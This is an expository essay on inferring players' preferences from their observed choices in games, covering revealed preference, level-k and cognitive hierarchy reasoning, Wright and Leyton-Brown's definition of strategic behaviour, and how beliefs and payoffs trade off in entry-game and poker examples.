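# Strategic and non-strategic models of other players when explaining a choice in a game

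## What it takes to explain a choice in a game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several people or organisations act and the result for each depends on what all of them do. Two supermarkets setting their prices are in a game, and so are two drivers approaching a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Theorists mostly start with what the players want and derive what they will do. In the reverse problem, an observer sees a player do something and asks what the player must have wanted for that action to make sense.

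Economists face this problem when they estimate a firm's hidden costs from its decisions, and engineers face it in traffic routing and electricity markets. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) use the term "inverse game theory" for recovering unknown utilities from observed play. This is difficult because a player's action in a game depends on both what the player wanted and what they believed about the others, and the observer sees neither.

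### Players, preferences and beliefs

Bonanno (2015) uses an episode of the British television show *Golden Balls* to introduce the vocabulary. Sarah and Steven are the *players*. Each has two *actions*, Split and Steal, and they choose at the same time. If both split, each gets 50,000 dollars. If one steals and the other splits, the player who steals gets 100,000 dollars and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything.

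The rules determine who gets what, but Sarah's sensible choice also depends on how she ranks the four outcomes. If she is greedy, she should steal, since stealing doubles her money if Steven splits and costs her nothing if he steals. But as Bonanno points out, she may not be greedy. A *utility function* represents a ranking as numbers, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The first two rows below are Bonanno's. The third imagines a Sarah who likes an even split but would rather they both left with nothing than have Steven take everything.

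| Sarah's utility if | both split | only Sarah steals | only Steven steals | both steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she is greedy | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| she is fair-minded and benevolent | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| she is fair-minded but resentful | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Steal is a *dominant action* for the greedy Sarah, meaning it is at least as good as Split whatever Steven does. Split is *strictly dominant* for the benevolent Sarah because it is better in both cases (4 against 3, and 2 against 1). Neither Sarah needs to consider what Steven will do in order to choose.

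The resentful Sarah needs a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over what her opponents will do, because she does better by splitting if Steven splits and by stealing if he steals. ("Opponents" means the other players, hostile or not.) Suppose she gives probability p to Steven's splitting. Then Split has an expected utility of 4p, and Steal has 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Split is her *best response* to the belief, the action with the highest expected utility, whenever p is at least one half. In the first two rows only the order of the numbers mattered, and Bonanno warns against reading anything else into such figures. Once a player weighs chances, the gaps between the numbers matter too, because they determine which risks she will accept.

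The general rule has the same shape. If μ(b) is the probability that the opponents do b, and u(a, b) is the player's utility when she does a and they do b, the expected utility of a is

U(a) = Σ μ(b) · u(a, b), summed over everything the opponents might do.

Some actions are not a best response to any belief. *Rationalizability* (Dean, 2017) gives an example with three actions, Top, Middle and Bottom, against an opponent who goes Left or Right. Top gives 2 against Left and −1 against Right, Bottom gives −1 and 2, and Middle gives 0 either way. If the opponent goes Left with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p − 1 from Top and 2 − 3p from Bottom. These add up to 1, so one of them is at least a half, and Middle, at 0, is never best. Neither Top nor Bottom alone beats Middle in every case, but a coin toss between them does, with an expected payoff of one half against either move. Middle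 is therefore a *strictly dominated action*, meaning that some alternative, possibly a random mixture, beats it whatever the opponents do. An observer who saw a player choose Middle could not explain the choice by adjusting the player's belief and would have to change the assumed payoffs instead.

### From a choice to a preference

Suppose that Sarah splits. An observer who knows the rules of the show but nothing about her can explain the choice by benevolence, whatever she expected Steven to do. The resentful preferences can also explain it, but only if she thought Steven was at least as likely to split as to steal.

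Had Sarah been alone, with 50,000 dollars in one open box and 100,000 in another, her choice would have pointed to her preference much more directly. Economists built a research programme on choices of that kind. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it from Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to rid economics of unobservable utility, to Sydney Afriat, who in 1967 showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Beliefs matter even in these choices. In an example that Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream, and an observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's later choices badly. Still, when someone chooses alone, an observer can often assume that the chooser knows what each option will bring. The observer can't assume this when two players move at once, because what each option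 brings depends on the other player's decision.

The game theorist Ken Binmore defended the view that payoffs in a game are just revealed preferences. His test case was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Adam and Eve each choose Dove or Hawk. Adam gets 3 if both choose Dove, 4 if he plays Hawk against her Dove, 2 if both choose Hawk, and 1 if he plays Dove against her Hawk. To assign these payoffs, Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove, and what he would do if he knew that she had chosen Hawk. If Adam would choose Hawk both times, the theorist gives Hawk the larger payoff in each case, and Adam, if he is consistent, will play Hawk whatever he guesses about Eve.

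Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, replies that Binmore's questions are about choices in two other problems, each with a single decision-maker. In the game itself, Adam does not know what Eve has chosen, so he chooses between strategies rather than sure outcomes. He never faces most of the choices between pairs of outcomes that a full ranking would require. The reply seems right for someone who only watches the game, since they see one action and do not have the answers to Binmore's questions. The questions would still be good ones for an experimenter who could put them to Adam.

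Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether, and used games as the most vivid illustration of why they cannot do without beliefs. Philosophers still dispute this conclusion, which is stronger than the reverse problem requires. But the dispute doesn't affect the practical point that nobody can infer a person's preference from a choice without taking the person's beliefs into account. One defence of revealed preference treats those beliefs as part of the circumstances of the choice, which, as Beck observes, amounts to admitting this.

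An explanation of an action in a game combines a preference with an assumption about the opponents. To *rationalise* a choice is to find preferences, and where necessary beliefs, that make it optimal. The *explaining set* contains all the preferences that rationalise the choice under a stated assumption about the opponents.

An explaining set can be informative even when the observer knows very little about the player's belief. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives an example in which a firm can bet on one of two technologies, for a payoff of 5 if it picks the winner and 3 if it does not. The firm can also wait and bet later, in which case its payoff is multiplied by δ, a number between 0 and 1. The firm waits. It can then get at most 5δ, but by tossing a coin and betting at once it could have expected 4, whichever technology wins. So no belief explains the delay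 if δ is below 4/5. If δ is 4/5 or more, the firm may have waited because it thought the odds were even and expected to learn the winner before it had to bet. The explaining set therefore runs from 4/5 up to 1, and the observer learns something about the firm's patience without finding out what the firm knew.

Unlike a technology, another player has interests. When the uncertainty is about another player, the observer can therefore also ask whether the belief makes sense as a belief about someone with aims, and may reject some explanations if it doesn't.

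"Rationalizable" has two meanings in the literature. Economists who study choice data call a set of observations "rationalizable" when some preference of the permitted kind would generate it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, use the word this way for a consumer's purchases over time, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) does so for choices by experimental subjects. In game theory, a *rationalizable strategy*, a concept due to Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, is one that survives when every player best responds to some belief, believes that the others do so too, and so on without end. *Who Observes Whom* (2026) belongs to this second tradition. There the theorist starts with the payoffs and asks which actions remain, whereas someone rationalising a choice starts with the action and looks for payoffs that would explain it. In what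 follows, "rationalise" always means to explain a choice, and "rationalizable" always has Bernheim's and Pearce's meaning.

### Explanation by indifference

Any action in any game has a trivial explanation, which is that the player does not care how things turn out. Every action is then optimal, including the one the observer saw. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, note that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour look rational, and they call the search for a rationalising utility "fundamentally ill-posed".

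Feik and colleagues score a candidate utility function by adding up what each player could have gained by switching to a better action while the others kept theirs. A score of zero means a perfect fit. Their utility functions are weighted sums of known features of the outcome, so multiplying all the weights by a number c also multiplies the score by c. If c is zero, the function describes a player who cares about nothing, and it fits any data perfectly. Feik and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. They say they do this to fix the scale, since doubling every utility changes nobody's behaviour, but the requirement also rules out setting all the weights to zero.

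Even partial indifference can cause trouble. If the greedy Sarah is certain that Steven will steal, she expects nothing either way, so Split is optimal for her, tied with Steal. An observer who accepts ties therefore cannot infer from Split that Sarah is not greedy. One remedy is to require *strict optimality*, which means that the action must be better than every alternative under the player's belief. This rules out a greedy Sarah as an explanation for Split, because Steal is better for her if she thinks there is any chance that Steven will split, and the two actions tie if she thinks there is none.

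Strict optimality alone is not enough, though. Suppose Sarah gets a utility of 1 from picking Split and 0 from picking Steal, regardless of the money. Split is then strictly optimal for her whatever she believes about the other player, but an observer could explain any action in any game this way. To exclude such explanations, the observer has to restrict the admissible preferences beforehand, on grounds other than the action itself. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that contestants care about money or that firms care about profit.

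Machine-learning researchers have tried another remedy for the single-agent version of the problem, in which they look for the reward function behind observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell (2000), favours the reward function that separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives as sharply as possible. This gives an answer, but only by adding a rule for choosing among the reward functions that explain the behaviour, and a player who only just preferred what she did would appear to prefer it strongly. Waugh and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that no reward function may fit once the trivial ones are excluded, because real players make mistakes and the observer's picture of their situation is only approximate.

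### The entry game

A small example lets us compare the assumptions. A firm and its rival are each deciding whether to enter a market, and neither sees the other's decision before making its own. The firm's payoffs are as follows.

| | rival stays out | rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| firm stays out | 0 | 0 |
| firm enters | t | t − 6 |

The number t is the value to the firm of entering the market alone, and it can be negative. If a rival also enters, the firm's payoff falls by 6. This structure comes from *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, in which Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer treat the size of that loss as unknown too and study what an econometrician can learn from the pattern of entry across many separate markets. Here the loss is known, there is a single market, and the observer sees only that the firm enters. The problem is to work out which values t could have.

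The table already restricts the admissible preferences considerably. Whatever t is, the firm prefers entering alone to entering with another firm, so total indifference is ruled out. Fixing the difference between those two payoffs at 6 also fixes the scale. If the firm's managers enjoy opening new branches, t includes that enjoyment. A choice that ties for the highest payoff counts as optimal.

Even so, the observer cannot determine t from the entry alone, because the observer does not know whether the firm expected its rival to enter. The observer can assume that the firm assigned a specific probability to the rival's entry, and ask for which values of t entering was the best response to that belief. An observer unwilling to guess at beliefs can instead assume that entering was dominant, meaning at least as good as staying out whatever the rival did. Or the observer can assume that the firm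 saw its rival as a reasoner with its own payoffs and its own decision to make, and allow the firm only beliefs under which the rival also acts sensibly.

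## What makes a model of another player strategic

An observer who assumes that the firm saw its rival as a reasoner is assuming that the firm had a strategic model of the rival. But writers on games use "strategic" in at least four senses, and a firm can be strategic in one sense but not in the others.

Sometimes "strategic" means holding beliefs about other players and acting on them. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) use it this way in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, where they ask whether language models form coherent beliefs about other agents and choose accordingly. A firm that enters a market because its rival entered only one of the last five similar markets would count as strategic in this sense, even if nobody at the firm had considered what the rival stood to earn.

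In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018) describe a strategic player as one who considers the other players' incentives, meaning what they stand to gain or lose. A firm that stays out of a market because its rival's costs have fallen is responding to the rival's incentives.

In textbooks, "strategic" often refers to influencing other players' choices. In LibreTexts' *Games and Strategic Behavior*, players are strategic when they recognise that "their choices will affect choices made by others", as when a firm builds a larger store than it needs so that its rival will stay away. Neither firm in the entry game can do this, because neither sees the other's decision before making its own.

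"Strategic" can also mean anticipating or reacting to what a particular player does. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) comes close to this meaning, defining strategic behaviour as a response to the actions a player anticipates from others. A wheat farmer who forecasts next year's price is anticipating the combined result of thousands of decisions, not any particular person's decision. A petrol station owner who copies the price across the road is reacting to one competitor, but needs no belief to do so because the price is on display.

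These senses call for different evidence. An observer who thinks the firm merely held a belief about its rival will want the rival's track record. If the firm was responding to the rival's incentives, the observer needs the rival's payoffs. If it was trying to influence the rival, the observer needs to know what each firm could see before deciding.

### The player and the player's opponents

Whether the observed player is strategic is a separate question from whether that player thinks the opponents are strategic. In many casinos, for example, a blackjack dealer must draw another card on 16 or less and stop on 17 or more, so a card counter may think hard about the dealer's likely hand but has no reason to think about what the dealer wants.

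Conversely, someone who always picks the action with the best worst-case outcome may believe that everyone else is scheming against them. This is a strategic model of the opponents, in a sense, but the person's choice doesn't depend on what the opponents actually want.

An observer who explains a player's choice by expected utility must first decide whether the opponents are strategic. Whether the observed player is strategic matters less directly, since it limits how that player could have formed a belief about the opponents.

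### Levels of reasoning

The *level-k* family of models gives explicit answers to both questions. Level-0 players follow a simple rule without reasoning about anyone. The rule is usually uniform play, in which every action is equally likely. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that all the others are level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that they are all level 1, and so on.

Suppose a firm has decided to enter a market and is choosing the size of its store, while a rival decides whether to enter too. The firm's payoffs are as follows.

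| | rival stays out | rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| kiosk | 4 | 4 |
| shop | 9 | 2 |
| superstore | 12 | 0 |

The rival may be reluctant or eager, and the firm knows which. Whatever the firm builds, a reluctant rival gets 10 from staying out and 0 from entering, and an eager rival gets the reverse.

A level-1 firm expects its rival to make either move with probability one half. Its expected payoffs are 4 from the kiosk, 5.5 from the shop and 6 from the superstore, so it builds the superstore. A level-2 firm expects a level-1 rival, which chooses the move with the higher expected payoff. If the rival is reluctant to enter, the level-2 firm expects to be alone and builds the superstore for a payoff of 12. If the rival is eager to enter, the level-2 firm expects it to do so and builds the kiosk.

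In the closely related *cognitive hierarchy model*, a level-2 player expects a mixture of level-0 and level-1 opponents, in proportion to how common each is, rather than assuming that everyone else is exactly one level below. If 70 per cent of these opponents are level 0, an eager rival stays out with probability 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The shop is then worth 9 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.65 = 4.45, against 4.2 for the superstore and 4 for the kiosk. The firm therefore builds the shop, whereas a level-2 firm in the level-k model would not build it against either rival.

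The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that models of this kind often predict people's first responses to a game better than *Nash equilibrium* does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player best responds to what the others actually do, but people playing a game for the first time have had little chance to learn what the others do.

All these models need a level 0 that really is non-strategic. Uniform play is one candidate, but Wright and Leyton-Brown report that richer level-0 rules can substantially improve predictions. One such rule is *maxmax*, under which a player picks the action with the highest possible payoff. This produces the same behaviour as believing that the opponents will do whatever makes that payoff possible and best responding to that belief, even though maxmax seems plainly non-strategic because the player only has to look at their own payoffs.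 More generally, a rule that mentions no beliefs may have an equivalent description that does, and an observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell the two descriptions apart.

### Two conditions on behaviour

Wright and Leyton-Brown define "strategic" by what a player does across different games, without reference to the player's thoughts. They start with a *behavioural model*, a function that takes any finite game, including every player's payoffs, and returns the probability that a given player chooses each action. Uniform play and level-2 play are both behavioural models.

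A behavioural model is *other responsive* if, in at least one game, changing only the other players' payoffs changes the player's behaviour. In the store game, for example, replacing a reluctant rival with an eager one leaves the firm's own payoffs unchanged, but a level-2 firm switches from the superstore to the kiosk.

The other condition, *domination aversion*, requires some concern for one's own payoffs. Roughly, if an action becomes bad enough compared with some alternative, whatever the opponents do, the player must all but stop choosing it. More exactly, take any small probability δ and any finite list V of payoff values. There must be a margin ζ such that the player chooses an action with probability below δ in every game where

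- some alternative beats the action by at least ζ against everything the opponents can do, and
- all the player's payoffs, except those from that alternative, are on the list V.

The margin leaves room for mistakes. In a *quantal best response*, a player chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(λU(a)), where U(a) is the action's expected utility and λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in utility. Better actions are more likely to be chosen, but not certain. If some alternative beats an action by z in every case, the player chooses that action with probability below exp(−λz). When λ is 1, a margin of 4.7 makes this probability less than one per cent. Such a player is domination averse even though they sometimes choose inferior actions.

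Wright and Leyton-Brown call a model *weakly strategic* if it meets both conditions and *strongly nonstrategic* if it fails either. They deliberately made the conditions easy to meet, so that a model that fails one is non-strategic by any reasonable definition.

A level-1 player who best responds to uniform play is strongly nonstrategic by Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition. The expected utility of each action is the average of the player's own payoffs from it over the opponents' possible moves, so changing the opponents' payoffs cannot change the player's choice. The player would be strategic under a definition based on beliefs, because they hold an explicit belief and maximise expected utility. Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition seems more useful to an observer, who would learn nothing about such a player by studying the opponents' payoffs.

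The result changes if level 0 follows maxmax instead. A level-1 firm then expects a reluctant rival to stay out, because staying out offers that rival its highest payoff, 10, and expects an eager rival to enter. The firm builds the superstore in one case and the kiosk in the other, so it is other responsive. Its model of the rival is still non-strategic, because a maxmax rival ignores the firm's payoffs. A strategic player can therefore have a non-strategic model of its opponents. It only has to believe that they care about their own payoffs.

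From level 2 upwards, the level-0 rule no longer affects the classification. A level-1 player best responds to whatever the level-0 rule predicts, so they never choose an action that another action beats in every case. A level-2 player knows this. Making one of the opponent's actions bad enough can therefore change what a level-2 player expects and, in a suitable game, what they do. Wright and Leyton-Brown use this argument to prove that all players of level 2 and above are weakly strategic, both in the level-k model and in the cognitive hierarchy model. They prove the same for players in a Nash equilibrium.

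### Scoring outcomes with one number

One pair of games is enough to show that a rule is other responsive, but showing that it is not means ruling out every pair, which could be hopeless for a rule with many adjustable parameters. Wright and Leyton-Brown offer a way to certify a rule as non-strategic based on how it can be constructed. A strategic player has to keep track of at least what each outcome is worth to the player and what it is worth to the others. A player who first reduces each outcome to one number should not be able to do this.

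A behavioural model is *elementary* if one can compute it in two steps. First, a function φ turns the payoffs at each outcome into a single score. Then a second function h, which can be any function, turns the table of scores into probabilities for the player's actions.

On its own, this restriction rules nothing out, because a single number can encode several. Payoffs of 12 and 7 can be written as 1207, and anyone who knows the code can recover both. Economists call this "dimension smuggling". To prevent it, Wright and Leyton-Brown allow only two kinds of scoring function. A *dictatorial* function depends on one player's payoff alone. A *non-encoding* function mixes payoffs so that, for any score and any player, there are outcomes with that score in which the player's payoffs are as far apart as one likes. The sum of two payoffs is non-encoding, since a total of 7 could come from 3 and 4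 or from 1,000,007 and −1,000,000.

Three familiar rules show how the construction works. Under *maxmin*, a player picks the action with the best worst case. In the store game, the worst cases are 4 for the kiosk, 2 for the shop and 0 for the superstore, so a maxmin firm builds the kiosk. The score is the firm's own payoff, and h selects the action whose minimum score is largest.

*Minimax regret* uses the same score with a different h. A player's regret is how far they fall short of the best they could have done against the opponents' actual move. If the rival stays out, the firm could have had 12, so its regret is 8 with the kiosk, 3 with the shop and 0 with the superstore. If the rival enters, the firm could have had 4, and the regrets are 0, 2 and 4. The largest possible regrets are 8, 3 and 4, so the firm builds the shop. Maxmin and minimax regret both yield bounds on a player's preferences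 without any belief, as the entry game will illustrate later. Under either rule, the firm treats an eager rival the same as a reluctant one.

*Maximum welfare* is less straightforward. A player finds the outcome with the highest total payoff for everyone and does their own part in it. With a reluctant rival, the highest total is 12 + 10 = 22, when the firm builds a superstore and the rival stays out. With an eager rival, it is 4 + 10 = 14, when the firm builds a kiosk and the rival enters. The firm therefore builds the superstore in the first case and the kiosk in the second, as a level-2 firm does. Maximum welfare is other responsive, so if it is non-strategic, that must be because it is not domination averse.

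Wright and Leyton-Brown show this with two games in which a player chooses Up or Down and the opponent's move makes no difference.

| | first game | second game |
|---|---|---|
| Up | player 10, opponent 0 | player 0, opponent 10 |
| Down | player 0, opponent 10 | player 10, opponent 0 |

The total is 10 for every outcome in both games, so a player who scores outcomes by their total must behave identically in both. But Up gives the player 10 more than Down in the first game and 10 less in the second. If that margin is large enough, a domination-averse player must choose Down less than half the time in the first game and Up less than half the time in the second. A player who behaves identically in both games can't do this, because the probabilities of Up and Down must add up to one. If 10 is too small a margin, it can be replaced with a million, and the totals will still be equal.

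The argument does not require the score to be a sum of payoffs. It needs only two outcomes with the same score but enormously different payoffs for the player, and the ban on smuggling guarantees that such outcomes exist. The same argument applies to a score that depends only on the opponent's payoff. The one exception is a score that depends only on the player's own payoff. A player who uses such a score may be domination averse but cannot be other responsive, because the score ignores the opponents' payoffs. So no elementary model meets both conditions.

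The converse is easier to prove. If a domination-averse player never responds to the others' payoffs, a theorist can take the player's own payoff as the score, set everyone else's payoffs to zero, and reproduce the behaviour exactly. Together these results give Wright and Leyton-Brown's theorem that *a domination-averse model is other responsive if and only if it is not elementary*. Every domination-averse model is therefore either weakly strategic or elementary, and none is both.

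The theorem is modest, because among domination-averse players the elementary ones are just those who use only their own payoffs. Its value is mainly practical. A researcher can give level-0 players a rich family of scoring rules, use data to select among them, and be sure that the selected rule is not strategic. This also matters for estimating preferences, because *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* estimates what players value together with how they reason. Averaging the predictions of several elementary models does not introduce strategic reasoning either.

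Applying non-strategic models one after another can produce a weakly strategic model. Consider a firm that avoids dominated actions in any game that has some, and otherwise follows maximum welfare. The store game has no dominated actions, so the firm follows maximum welfare there and switches from the superstore to the kiosk when the rival is eager. In games with dominated actions, it never chooses one. The firm therefore passes both tests and is weakly strategic, although it never predicts what its rival will do. This shows that a weakly strategic player need not hold a belief about anyone. Wright and Leyton-Brown, who construct a rule of this kind, also prove that no such sequence can reproduce level-2 play or Nash equilibrium in every game.

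A further difficulty for an observer trying to discover preferences is that Wright and Leyton-Brown take the payoffs as given, and their classification of a player can depend on which payoffs the observer enters. Suppose a player cares about both players' total winnings and carefully works out what her opponent will do before she acts. If the observer enters only money, the player fails domination aversion, since she would accept any loss that brought the opponent a larger gain, and so she counts as strongly nonstrategic. If the observer enters what she actually values, the same behaviour can be a best response to an opponent who avoids clearly bad actions, and she counts as weakly strategic. An observer who does not yet know what the player values therefore cannot apply the definition without assuming some of the preferences they are trying to discover.

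### What a single action can reveal

Both conditions concern behaviour across many games, but the observer in the reverse problem may see only one action in one game. If the rival in the store game is eager, every choice the firm could make has both a strategic and a non-strategic explanation, even when the observer knows all the payoffs.

| the firm builds | a strategic firm that would do so | a non-strategic firm that would do so |
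|---|---|---|
| kiosk | level 2 in a cognitive hierarchy, expecting 50% of rivals to be level 0 | maxmin |
| shop | the same, expecting 70% | minimax regret |
| superstore | the same, expecting 90% | level 1, expecting uniform play |

The same is true of any action in any game. Some strongly nonstrategic player always chooses the action in that position on the list, whatever the payoffs, and some weakly strategic player chooses it in this one game and reasons at level 2 in all others. This holds even for a strictly dominated action, because domination aversion constrains behaviour only when the action is dominated by more than some threshold, and that threshold can be larger than the margin in this game. Without further assumptions, then, we can't tell from one action which kind of player chose it.

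A second observation can show that the firm is other responsive, if the firm does not randomise and builds a superstore against a reluctant rival but a kiosk against an eager one. No finite number of observations could show that it isn't, since it might respond to its rival's payoffs in some game that nobody has watched it play. In a two-player *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player who uses maxmin and may randomise will play a Nash equilibrium. Someone who watched only such games could easily mistake this player for a strategic one. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that, unlike a strategic player, the maxmin player would treat every other game as zero-sum too.

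Researchers make progress by considering a short list of rules instead of every possible one. Kline (2018), in *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*, gives conditions under which data are sufficient to identify the rules people use, and estimates the model on an experiment with two-player games. Kline allows the same person to reason in different ways at different times. This seems realistic, but it means that two observations of the same person may not come from the same rule, and comparing the two rivals requires that they do.

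In the reverse problem, the payoffs are also uncertain. Suppose the observer sees the firm build the shop but does not know what the superstore would have earned without a rival, which the table gives as 12. If the firm was level 1 and expected uniform play, the observer would infer that this payoff is at most 11, since the shop's expected payoff was 5.5. If the firm was level 2 in the level-k model and faced a reluctant rival, the observer would infer that it is at most 9. If the firm was level 2 and faced an eager rival, no value explains the choice, because the firm expected the rival to enter and the kiosk would then have earned more than the shop.

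## Explaining a choice as the best response to a specific belief

If an observer knows what the player believed, finding the explaining set is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the player chose action a, and let p(s) be the probability she gave to the opponents' doing s. A utility function u rationalises her choice if, for every alternative b,

Σ p(s) · [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0, summed over everything the opponents might do.

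The term in brackets is the advantage of a over b when the opponents do s. The sum averages that advantage using the player's own probabilities. A case she thought impossible gets no weight, so we can't infer from her choice how much she would have liked or disliked it.

### One inequality for each alternative

The probabilities are now fixed and the utilities are unknown, so each alternative gives one linear inequality in the utilities. We can picture a utility function as a point with one coordinate for each outcome. The points that satisfy an inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the explaining set contains the points that satisfy every inequality. Total indifference is the origin, which lies on every boundary.

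Sarah, the game-show contestant, has only one alternative to Split, so there is one inequality. It depends on Split's advantage over Steal if Steven splits and its advantage if he steals. These two numbers are −1 and 0 for the greedy Sarah, 1 and 1 for the benevolent one, and 1 and −1 for the resentful one. We can plot the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. If Sarah is certain that Steven will split, the boundary is the vertical axis, and every point on it or to its right explains her choice. As she becomes less certain that he will split, the boundary rotates about the origin, until it reaches the horizontal axis when she is certain that he will steal.

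The benevolent Sarah stays in the explaining set throughout, the resentful one drops out halfway, and the greedy one enters only at the very end. Changing the belief therefore removes some preferences from the set and adds others.

With more than one alternative, one inequality can limit the unknown payoff while another limits only the belief. In the example of the firm that built a shop when it could have built a kiosk or a superstore, suppose again that the observer does not know x, the superstore's payoff without a rival. If the firm gave probability q to the rival's entry, the shop's expected payoff was 9 − 7q. For the shop to be at least as good as the superstore, x(1 − q) must be no more than 9 − 7q. For it to be at least as good as the kiosk, which always pays 4, q must be at most 5/7, whatever x is. So the highest x that explains the shop rises from 9 when q is 0 to 14 when q is 5/7,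 and for any higher q no value of x explains it.

### The bound in the entry game

In the entry game, only t, the value of entering alone, is unknown. If the firm expected its rival to enter with probability q, its expected payoff from entering was

(1 − q)t + q(t − 6) = t − 6q.

Staying out pays 0, so entering was a best response if and only if t ≥ 6q.

| probability of the rival's entry | values of t that explain entry |
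|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or more |
| 1/2 | 3 or more |
| 1 | 6 or more |

If the firm expected more competition, the same action implies a more valuable market. An error of 0.1 in the observer's estimate of q makes the bound wrong by 0.6.

Unlike Sarah's explaining sets, these are nested, so each one contains all those for higher q. This is because the advantage of entering is t without a rival and t − 6 with one, which puts all the admissible firms on a single diagonal line in the picture. The boundary still turns as q changes, but this only moves the point where it cuts that line up or down.

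### Where the belief comes from

The observer might rely on an opponent's habit, such as opening a branch in every town with a railway station. This commits the observer to claiming that the habit held in this market and that the firm knew about it.

Estimating q from past frequencies requires a further assumption about which cases the firm thought comparable. Suppose the rival entered 20 of the last 100 markets. If the firm counted all of them, q is 0.2 and t must be at least 1.2. But suppose 30 of those markets were large towns, and the rival entered 15 of the 30. If the firm was considering a large town, it may have counted only the large towns, in which case q is 0.5 and t must be at least 3.

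Economists often assume *rational expectations*, which means that the player knows the true probabilities. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, finds this implausible in most settings, because people trying to learn the probabilities face the same inference problems as economists, who often fail to solve them. In his example from research on education, if young people ignore their own ability when they forecast what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they account for it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the earnings.

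Manski would rather ask people for their probabilities. The observer must then assume that the answer matches the belief behind the choice, and answers can depend on how the question is worded. In a bargaining experiment reported in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2008), they depended on whether the question was about acceptance or rejection. Manski also suggests letting people give a range. If the firm puts its rival's chance of entry between 30 and 50 per cent, entry is optimal under at least one belief in the range when t is 1.8 or more, and under all of them when t is 3 or more.

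Finally, the observer can derive the belief from a theory of how the opponents reason, such as Nash equilibrium or a level-k model. This usually requires knowing the opponents' payoffs, and it assumes that the player applied the same theory. Game theorists have disagreed about how far rationality alone can determine what a player should believe. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey applied subjective probability to games in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. According to *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), they held that players should maximise expected utility given their own probabilities, but that no standard of rationality determines how they should form probabilities about other players. On this view, whether the others are rational is an empirical question. John Harsanyi replied, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*,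 that this approach ignores information when the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

Harsanyi's point helps an observer who has independent reason to think the firm saw its rival as rational. If the observer has no such reason, Kadane and Larkey seem right that the observer has to find out what the firm believed.

### Opponents as weather

Whichever source the observer uses, the opponents' reasons don't matter once the belief is fixed, because the inequality contains only the player's utilities and her probabilities. A farmer who thinks there is an even chance of drought has the same kind of problem as a firm that thinks there is an even chance of a rival.

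For explaining one past choice, this does no harm. The rival may have been reasoning hard, but if the firm gave its entry a probability of one half, the bound on t is still 3. (The formula does use the same probabilities for every action, which would be wrong if the rival could see the firm's move and react to it.)

The observer can go wrong by carrying the belief over to new circumstances. Suppose the market grows and t rises by 2. The rival benefits too and becomes more likely to enter, so q rises from 1/2 to 5/6. The firm's expected payoff, t − 6q, does not change, because the extra competition lowers it by 2 and offsets the rise in t. An observer who kept q at 1/2, as if the rival were no more responsive to market growth than the weather, would see the firm behave as before and wrongly conclude that the growth was worth nothing to it.

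Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, makes a similar objection to Timothy Bresnahan's influential method for measuring how competitive an industry is. The method uses shifts in demand to estimate a firm's conjecture about its rivals, treated as a fixed number. If the firm's beliefs change along with demand, the method can't separate those beliefs from the firm's costs.

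### How beliefs and preferences trade off

The main objection to explaining choices this way is that the observer usually has to infer both the belief and the preference from the same action. A firm with t = 1 would enter if it thought its rival was very unlikely to enter (q = 0.1), and so would a firm with t = 5 that thought its rival was very likely to enter (q = 0.8).

More data of the same kind would not be enough to determine both t and q. Aguirregabiria considers a researcher who has data on an unlimited number of markets and knows how often a firm enters and how its private costs vary. The researcher can then calculate the firm's expected gain from entering, excluding those private costs. If that gain is 2 in our entry game, then t − 6q = 2, which holds if t is 2 and q is 0, if t is 5 and q is one half, or if t is 8 and q is 1. In Aguirregabiria's two-firm model, the effect of competition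 is also unknown, so there is one equation with three unknowns.

Stuart Armstrong describes a more drastic case in *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. Only one combination of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing confidently. She may think she is ahead, judging by the cards, or behind, judging by Bob's manner. She may want to win the money, or to lose in order to gain Bob's favor.

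| | Alice wants to win | Alice wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| she thinks her hand is better | call | fold |
| she thinks Bob's hand is better | fold | call |

If Alice calls, the observer can rule out only two of the four combinations of goal and belief, so she may still have either goal and either belief. The same is true if she folds.

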